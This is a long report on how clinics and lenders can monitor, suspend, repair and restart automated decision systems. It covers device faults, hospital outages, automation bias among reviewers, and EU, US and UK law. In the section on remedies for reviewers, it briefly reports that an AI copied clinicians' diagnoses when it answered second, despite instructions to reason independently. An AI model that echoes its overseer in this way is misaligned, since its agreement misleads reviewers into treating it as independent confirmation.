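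Stopping insulin completely has injured people. The Tandem Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user, and its software checks the current through that motor. Some versions of the software could wrongly detect a fault in the motor, stop all insulin delivery and disconnect the pump from the glucose sensor and the phone app. By November 4, 2025, Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025). The pump also has audible alerts, so even if the motor had failed, it would probably have been safer to sound an alarm and keep delivering insulin.

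### What hospital outages show

Studies of hospitals that lost their computers without warning give a rough guide to the effects of an unplanned stop. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organization out of its systems and demand payment. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied such attacks on US hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

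The working-paper version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and compares those hospitals with hospitals elsewhere in the same state. It found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients who died in the hospital might have died within weeks anyway. The increase in hospital deaths was larger among Black patients, at 62–73%. A fallback under strain can be unfair too, so an organization should keep comparing groups while staff make the decisions.

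For *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and collected further accounts from Reddit. They found two groups of patients especially vulnerable. One group needed treatment within minutes or hours, as after a stroke. The other depended on digital systems for continuing care and could deteriorate quickly without it, including people with diabetes or cancer and people who rely on community prescriptions. A clinic that suspends prescription renewals should start by identifying the patients who depend on continuing care, because they are at home and nobody is monitoring them.

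When an attack cut visits to its infusion center by 63%, one cancer service in the review rationed chemotherapy using written priority tiers, which favored patients who faced organ damage or worsening pain. Elsewhere, clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. A fallback needs information as well as people. Parkview Health in Indiana now keeps a separate, read-only copy of its patient records for such emergencies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*.

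The harm can spread to organizations whose computers still work. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) describes two emergency departments during a month-long attack on a nearby health system. The departments had more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more patients who left without being seen. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals, but an average over all patients can hide a large effect on a small group who need urgent care. Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests in which survival with good brain function at neighboring hospitals fell from 40% to 4.5%.

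Other outages were milder. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that English hospitals infected in the 2017 attack admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted more than 750 US hospitals. The median interruption was about five hours, though some lasted over 48 (Gamble, *UCSD Study*). TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reported that Mass General Brigham canceled all non-urgent visits on the day of the outage and kept emergency care open.

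A planned suspension of one hospital model should do much less harm per day than a ransomware attack, so these figures do not predict what a suspension would do. Ransomware can disable records, telephones, scanners and laboratory systems together, while doctors who lose a risk score still have the patient's chart. But a suspension may last far longer than an outage, and staff who have not made a decision unaided for years may be slow at first.

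### Testing a repair before restarting

A lack of new alarms is weak evidence that a repair has worked. The lender's car loan monitor takes about 14 weeks on average to detect a serious fall in approvals for a small age group, so it could easily miss a continuing problem in that group during the first two weeks after a restart.

The lender should first reproduce the fault. If it runs the stored monthly incomes through the old setup and gets the same wrong refusals, it has probably found the cause. It then replays the same cases through the repaired system. The model normally refuses about 800 of a week's 2,300 applicants. If it refused 1,900 during the fault, the repair should reverse about 1,100 of those refusals and leave the other 800 in place. It should not change decisions from the weeks before the fault.

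A replay has to use the data as it stood when the software made each decision. If the clinic replays March's renewals with today's records, the software can use a blood test that nobody had ordered at the time, so it will look better than it is.

The repaired software then runs in shadow mode, and the clinic could require that doctors dispute no more than 3 of 200 renewals before it is restarted. The clinic now assumes the software is faulty until it passes this test. Software with a true rate of 4%, twice the clinic's limit, would pass about 4% of the time, and healthy software with a rate of 1% would pass about 86% of the time. But if the clinic simply repeated the test after each failure, software with the 4% rate would have an 18% chance of passing within five attempts, so every failure should lead to a new investigation.

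To check for rare, serious errors, the clinic can test the system on several hundred stored or invented records that contain known drug interactions, kidney disease and other hazards. It can learn more from these than from shadow renewals, because even 3,000 shadow renewals without a dangerous one would show only that the rate of dangerous renewals is probably below 1 in 1,000.

A repair can also create a new fault. MiniMed's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) concerns pump software that could stop insulin after an unexpected error. The company had received 119 complaints about this. An update fixed the problem and appeared to install normally, but if the user was wearing a certain sensor during the update, a later safety check could permanently disable the pump. The company received 141 complaints about the new fault and one report of serious harm, though it could not confirm the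 cause. It told users who had worn the sensor during the update to restart the sensor even if everything seemed to be working.

Restarting in stages limits the damage from such surprises. The clinic could begin with one site and its lowest-risk medicines, and doctors could approve each renewal at first, as in Utah's trial. The first group should include every common combination of software, device and type of patient. A trial among users without the affected sensor would have missed MiniMed's problem.

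Before the software resumes, staff also need to enter whatever they recorded on paper. If a doctor prescribed a blood thinner during the suspension and the record does not show it, even a repaired system could approve a drug that is dangerous to take with it. The waiting cases should return to the software in batches, because releasing thousands at once would repeat any remaining error in all of them.

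### Correcting decisions already made

The fault usually began before the alarm, so the search for affected applicants has to include earlier decisions. The lender can rerun each day's applications through the repaired system, working backward until the new decisions match the original ones. It can then compare the decisions one by one and contact the people whose result would have changed.

Unfairness between groups is harder to trace to individuals. The car loan monitor does not identify which young people the lender wrongly refused before the alarm. The lender can find the likely ones by running the previous version of the model on the same applications and listing the young people it would have approved but the faulty update refused. If the previous version was also unfair, a person will need to review every refusal of a young applicant.

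| Mistake | First step | Further remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a loan | Offer a new decision without another fee or credit check | Compensate for extra borrowing costs and correct any records |
| Approved an unaffordable loan | Contact the borrower before payments are missed | Lower the payments and waive late fees |
| Gave an unsafe treatment | Telephone the patient and the pharmacy the same day | Examine the patient and arrange a safe replacement |
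| Denied or delayed a treatment | Find out how long the patient has gone without it | Restart it under supervision, since the old dose may no longer be safe |

A new decision may not be enough for a refused applicant. Someone who borrowed $4,000 elsewhere for a year at 30% interest instead of 12%, and repaid it all at the end, paid $720 more. If that person has since lost their job, approving the original loan could do further harm, and it would be better for the lender to pay them the $720. The lender also should not demand immediate repayment from borrowers it approved by mistake, because they have probably spent the money.

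The clinic should start with the patients in most danger, those who may still be taking an unsafe medicine. Patients may not act on a message they are sent. MiniMed used its records to contact people who might have the affected software, and asked them to confirm that they had read the notice and followed the instructions. A clinic could do the same and telephone those who do not reply.

The list should include people harmed by the suspension as well as by the fault. Some applicants withdrew while they waited, some patients received a seven-day supply and no follow-up, and a temporary rule may have refused people who qualified. A search for the software's errors will not find them. The lender should also mark all decisions from the faulty period in its data, or the next version of the model may learn from them.

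## How well people decide when cases are handed to them

Loan officers decide the cases that the lender's software refers to them, doctors recheck the clinic's renewals, and staff take over all decisions during a suspension. These arrangements all depend on people noticing the software's errors, but three problems make that less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Vigilance falls when errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. People also lose skill when they seldom make the decisions themselves.

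| Problem | In routine review | In an emergency takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A doctor signs a drafted renewal despite a warning in the record | Staff deciding by hand still follow the scores left on file |
| Falling vigilance | A loan officer who has seen 500 sound proposals skims the next one | The supervisor is slow to see that the software has failed |
| Skill loss | The reviewer can no longer tell a bad answer from a good one | Staff work slowly and make mistakes they would once have avoided |

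### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

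| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the last 40 scans correctly, and a very experienced one between 28 and 29. Someone who accepted every suggestion without review would get 28 right.

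The reason is that reviewers spoil some right answers as well as correcting wrong ones. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, review improves accuracy only when

e × r > (1 − e) × s

Suppose 2% of the clinic's drafted renewals are wrong and a doctor catches half of them. Review reduces the total number of errors, counting needless blocks, only if the doctor wrongly blocks fewer than about 1% of the good drafts. The clinic can accept more needless blocks than that, because a blocked renewal usually causes a delay, while a missed error may injure the patient. As the software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions.

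The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time and nobody's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

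Training does not seem to remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes planted in them. About 70% of the physicians consulted the tool, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, as many people suspect.

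The people who benefit most from good advice may also be the most vulnerable to bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Much of that benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased. Hospitals that assign routine review to their most junior doctors because the work is dull are therefore giving it to the doctors least able to do it.

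Reviewers can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Warning reviewers to be more skeptical may therefore only replace one kind of error with the other, and they need a way to tell right advice from wrong.

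### When errors are rare

Errors were common in these experiments. They appeared in 12 of the 40 cases in the mammogram study and in three of the six in a trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A doctor who signs 300 drafted renewals a week, 1% of them wrong, encounters only three errors a week. If one draft in 5,000 is dangerous, the doctor encounters a dangerous one about every four months. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

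*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the official investigation to reconstruct an extreme case, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018. Uber expected the driver, its employee, to keep hands and feet just above the controls, because touching them would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action from the driver. Its software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the time a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

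A supervisor at the lender has days to respond, while the driver had a fraction of a second. But both jobs involve long stretches with nothing to do, followed by a sudden need to work out what has gone wrong. A supervisor who has read no applications for six months will need some of those days just to learn what a normal application looks like.

### Losing the ability to decide alone

Automation gives people less practice and changes the kinds of cases they practice on. A loan officer who once decided 100 applications a week may now see only the 20 that the software finds doubtful. The officer becomes good at odd cases but gets out of practice with ordinary ones, which make up most of the queue when the software is suspended. New staff are even less prepared, because they may never have decided an ordinary case unaided.

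In medicine the worry is strongest for trainees. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* explains that emergency doctors must list possible diagnoses, put the dangerous ones first and revise the list as results come in. A trainee who asks a model for the list may not learn to make one. The review bases this warning largely on opinion pieces and surveys, which record teachers' fears but cannot measure how much skill anyone has lost.

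Measuring the loss of skill is difficult. A hospital could compare doctors' unaided work before and after it introduced a tool, but a decline in performance might have other causes. Doctors may save the tool for their hardest patients, the mix of patients may change, or the workload may rise. A more reliable test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for six months, then have both groups decide the same cases unaided. A hospital would need to start this test before all its doctors had the tool.

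### Comparing loan officers with models

The findings of the clinical experiments apply only partly to lending. A radiologist can check an automated suggestion against the scan, and a biopsy may later show whether it was correct. A loan officer has to predict whether an applicant will repay over several years, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

That gap makes it misleading to compare the model directly with loan officers. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications for its larger loans to the model and another 1,000 to loan officers who cannot see the model's scores. As before, a good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000.

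| | Model | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Defaults | 60 | 32 |
| Default rate | 10% | 8% |
| Profit before staff costs | $240,000 | $208,000 |

The officers have a lower default rate only because they approved fewer people, and their decisions earned less. At $250 a review, their decisions lose $42,000 overall. A lender that compared only default rates would prefer the officers, even though 200 more people would go without a loan.

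Most lenders only want to know whether officers should be able to overrule the model in a limited number of cases. When an officer approves someone the model refused, the loan goes ahead and the lender can see whether it is repaid. When an officer refuses someone the model approved, there is no loan to observe, so the lender could act on a random half of these refusals and lend to the other half. If officers wanted to refuse 100 such people, the lender would refuse 50 and lend to 50. Refusing saves money when the risk of default is above one in six. If 15 of the 50 borrowers default, the officers have spotted something that the model missed. If five default, the officers' overrides lose money and shut out reliable borrowers. The lender should leave anyone whose file shows that the loan would cause hardship out of the test, even though this makes it less complete.

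Officers' discretion can also bring discrimination back into a system that had little of it. If a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and officers then reverse 60 refusals in one group and 15 in the other, the approval rates become 76% and 71.5%, even though no single reversal looks unfair. A model's bias is consistent, so an investigator can test for it by rerunning the model with a changed input. Officers' reasons are harder to recover and may differ from one officer to another. The lender therefore needs to apply its fairness conditions to decisions after any overrides, and to count overrides by group.

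### Review as cover for a flawed system

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. People often cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies fail to prevent harm. The promise of a human check still reassures the public, and it lets an organization adopt software that it would otherwise have had to justify with evidence. When something goes wrong, the organization can blame the reviewer.

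The Uber case fits the last part of this argument. Chiodo and colleagues point out that criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, even though the software had failed to recognize a pedestrian and the company had a poor safety culture. They borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame in this way, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

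Utah refused to halt its prescription-renewal trial on the grounds that a physician reviewed every refill, which is the kind of reassurance that Green distrusts. But those physicians disagreed with about 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, so they were not approving them automatically. Green's objection will carry more weight once that review ends, if officials still cite it as evidence that the software is safe. It also applies to any organization that cites its reviewers as a safeguard but has never measured how many errors they catch.

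Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three ways to place a person in a system. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process continue or stop it, like a loan officer who may accept or block the software's proposal. In an endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking one of three loan offers. In an involved interaction, the person answers the software's questions along the way, such as whether an income is regular or a debt belongs to the applicant. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question shows the person part of what the software is doing and gives them a chance to correct it. However, after 20 exchanges it is hard to tell whose answer caused a bad decision, and answering the questions is tiring.

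An endpoint action can also revert to trivial monitoring if the person always takes the first option. How an arrangement fails therefore matters more than what it is called, and Chiodo and colleagues sort these failures into five types.

| Where the failure lies | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Machine | The software reads monthly incomes as annual |
| Process | Officers have two minutes for each file |
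| Interface | The screen shows a score but not the income behind it |
| Person | A tired officer accepts a proposal without reading the file |
| Outside pressure | Workplace targets reward fast approvals |

All five types could contribute to one wrong refusal. After an inquiry, the lender might record "human error" and send the officer for training, leaving the other four unaddressed. The list comes from ethics consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022 and from earlier research, so it is a good checklist for an investigator, but it doesn't show how common each type is.

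### Doubts about keeping people in the loop

Financial firms and officials voiced similar doubts in 2026, mainly about AI agents. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers thought agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member expected errors to become so varied and hard to detect that firms would need to monitor the components of a system while it runs. Both documents record participants' opinions, not the Bank's, and firms that pay for manual checks have a reason to want fewer of them.

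Officials partly share this view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. In a June consultation paper, the FSB calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of steps toward a goal and go wrong at any of them, so the FSB suggests that firms may need other AI systems to help monitor agents.

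The FSB still includes human oversight among its 12 recommended practices, but calls it meaningful only when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. The doubts about agents apply less to an ordinary credit model, which makes one decision per applicant, because a person with the time and the file can review that decision.

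### Where review works

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* provides some of the best evidence for review. In its randomized trial, general cardiologists oversaw AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They caught most of it, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. One invention was a feature of the heart muscle that was absent from the scan results, the kind of mistake a specialist can check in moments. Software and radiologists together also found more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial, where a radiologist read every scan.

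Ease of checking may explain much of the difference between these results and the failures. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its answers are harder to check. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had to judge a subtle category by eye. Utah's doctors could not check a blood test that was missing from the information in front of them.

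Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer understands the system, has the self-control to act on their own judgment, can intervene effectively, and shares the aims of the oversight. To meet them, the clinic needs to give the doctor the latest test results next to each draft, enough time to read them, and the right to refuse a renewal without explaining it to a manager. A clinic that cannot provide these would do better to exclude the medicine from automation than to require a doctor's signature on the drafts.

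### Remedies for reviewers

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested the common proposal that people should decide before they see the software's answer. Either the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first, and a program then compared the two opinions and commented on where they differed. The 70 clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% accurate when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Going first therefore gave clinicians no visible advantage on average, though average accuracy does not settle whether it helps them catch the occasional wrong answer.

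The trial also found that the AI tended to copy the clinician when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Agreement from software that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore not independent confirmation. If the clinic wants two opinions, it has to hide the doctor's answer from the software as well. Doing this for every renewal would cancel the time saved, but doing it for a random one in ten would show how often the two agree independently.

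An organization can measure its reviewers' vigilance directly by planting faulty cases, called seeded errors, among the cases they review. Suppose the clinic adds 20 faulty drafts to the 1,200 that a doctor reviews each month, and the doctor passes by catching at least 16. A doctor who catches 90% of errors will pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches half will almost never pass. If the original 1,200 drafts contain 12 errors, the planted ones raise the share of faulty drafts from 1% to 2.6%, which gives the doctor more reason to stay alert. The clinic must block every test draft before it reaches the pharmacy. It should also vary the faults, or doctors will learn to spot the tests. The clinical trials show that planted errors reveal overreliance, but not that repeated tests cure it.

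The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. A doctor who signs 200 drafts in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to open a blood test. Allowing three minutes for each draft would limit the doctor to 20 an hour. But time alone is not enough. The physicians who made poor use of the language model in the 2024 trial spent almost nine minutes on each case. The FSB recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. This would at least stop penalizing loan officers who take ten minutes to find a misread income.

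The evidence for explanations and general training is weaker than their popularity suggests. Showing the reasons for an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, ran three pilots in which employees, researchers and students reflected on an AI scenario, chose the risk that worried them most and listened to one another's recommendations. Such sessions may help a team write better stopping conditions, but spotting a faulty draft late in the workday is a different skill.

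Regular practice without the tool is the most natural way to counter skill loss, and it would also give the organization a baseline for how well its staff decide alone. The support for it comes more from reasoning than from trials. It also raises an ethical problem, because if the tool improves decisions, patients seen on a practice day get worse ones. The clinic can avoid most of this problem by having doctors practice on stored cases with known outcomes. The lender can have officers decide a few dozen ordinary applications a month without seeing the score, then compare their decisions with the model's before telling anyone the result. Neither exercise reproduces the pressure of a real suspension, so drills that test suspending the tool should sometimes run long enough for staff to work through a queue of live cases.

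## What the law requires of hospitals and lenders

No statute requires something called an "ethics switch", but several laws require parts of one. These laws apply to different organizations and take effect on different dates.

| Duty | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Binding from December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices | Mostly guidance | General duties on lenders, plus guidance |
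| Allow human intervention | Binding now for fully automated decisions | Binding on health insurers in some states | Binding since February 2026 for fully automated decisions |
| Suspend a harmful system | Binding from the same two dates | No general duty on hospitals or lenders | No express duty |
| Report harm to authorities | Binding now for medical devices, later for credit scoring | Binding for medical devices | General duty on lenders to inform their regulator |
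| Explain a decision | Binding now for fully automated decisions | Binding for loan refusals | Binding for fully automated decisions |

### Which European date applies

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer, while a lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

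A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. The high-risk uses listed in the law include assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. For software, this generally means class IIa and above.

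These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. National Law Review confirms that the listed uses include credit assessment.

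Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in service when the rules for it take effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 could keep using it unchanged without complying, while a competitor that launches one in January 2028 must comply at once. It is debatable whether yearly retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, lenders have a reason to delay retraining a model that has drifted. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. This may include systems at many public hospitals.

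The European Commission can also lighten the duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify how. It may limit articles that include the provider's duties to design for human oversight and to correct faults, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to suspend.

### Monitoring

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for loans, because a default can take a year to appear and the lender then needs to compare it with the original decision. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. They meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance, so the AI Act may change little for them.

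Article 72 separately requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform in use. The 2026 amendments dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

US banks have guidance on monitoring but no binding rule. In April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It recommends checking whether models, including those bought from vendors, still perform as expected when products, customers or markets change. If one doesn't, the bank may need to adjust the model's results, recalibrate it or rebuild it.

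SR 26-2 has limits that matter for an ethics switch:

- It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.
- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It leaves out generative AI, AI agents and simple fixed rules, such as the invented lender's rule against lending to anyone without a verified identity.
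- It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses a few dozen reliable young borrowers costs a large bank little, so the bank could rate the risk as low.

The regulators give their reasons in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They cite their own experience, industry feedback and changes in technology, and argue that practices suited to one bank may not suit another. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

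The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. The objection is strongest for agents. SR 26-2 still covers ordinary credit models, although banks can disregard its advice.

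The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The agency uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and agents. It creates no new requirements, but suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and set thresholds to match the consequences of a failure. Neither document applies directly to an online lender that is not a bank.

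In the US, the binding rules apply mainly to medical device makers rather than hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to a model and how the company will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to repair a model that has drifted, but it does not require hospitals to check whether the model works on their own patients.

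Since 2016, federal law has excluded certain software that gives clinicians recommendations from the definition of a medical device, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for those recommendations. Software that renews a prescription without a clinician does not fit that exclusion.

A 2024 federal civil rights rule required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends local monitoring, checks for bias and confidential reporting of safety events. Hospitals do not lose their accreditation for ignoring this guidance.

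According to Addleshaw Goddard, the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made no AI-specific rules for lenders. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable. A 2026 review for the FCA left both in place, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has a separate statement on model risk.

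Firms complained that they could not tell how these general duties applied to new uses of AI. The FCA responded in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programs. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a warning that is directly relevant to suspension, because a lender that cannot operate without its vendor's model will be reluctant to switch it off.

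The examples create no new rules, but a lender that ignores them takes a risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for firms and technology companies that develop AI agents for financial services.

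### Monitoring for discrimination

Until July 2026, a US lender could break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without meaning to discriminate. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements that law, a neutral policy could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others and the lender either had no adequate business reason for it or could have used a fairer alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed the test, reasoning that the statute does not authorize it.

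Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using a proxy for race. But a model has no intentions, and its developers may never have thought about the variable that causes a gap between groups. A law against only intentional discrimination therefore covers few of the problems that a selection ratio can reveal.

The Fair Housing Act still allows effects-based claims over mortgages. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 but required the person suing to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. The Act does not cover car loans or age discrimination, so federal law no longer provides an effects test to support the invented lender's monitor for young car buyers. State law may still provide one, and states can also use their consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest. A lender that operates nationally may find it simpler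 to keep one monitor than to switch it off state by state.

European law has moved toward making it easier to monitor automated decisions for bias. A lender that wants to compare approval rates by ethnicity needs data that privacy law normally protects. Regulation 2026/1744 lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

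This could give better results than guessing race from surnames and addresses, as US lenders do. However, the deletion rule suits a one-time audit better than a permanent monitor, which needs the same information about every new group of applicants. The regulation also permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to.

### Human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, which usually require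 explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

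Under the ruling, influence matters more than the formal order of events. A similar argument could apply to a hospital model whose score determines who gets a treatment, though the court has not decided such a case. The court also left open how much independent thought is enough for a person to count as making the decision. A loan officer who overturns 20% of proposals after reading the files is clearly deciding, but a court could not tell from a rate of 0.1% whether the officer reads them.

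The AI Act will add duties on design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although experiments show that trained reviewers can miss many.

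The UK has loosened its own version of Article 22. According to the guide by GLACIS (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Another online guide, *FCA AI strategy*, explains that an organization can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to make fully automated decisions, as long as it does not use specially protected data such as health records. It must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

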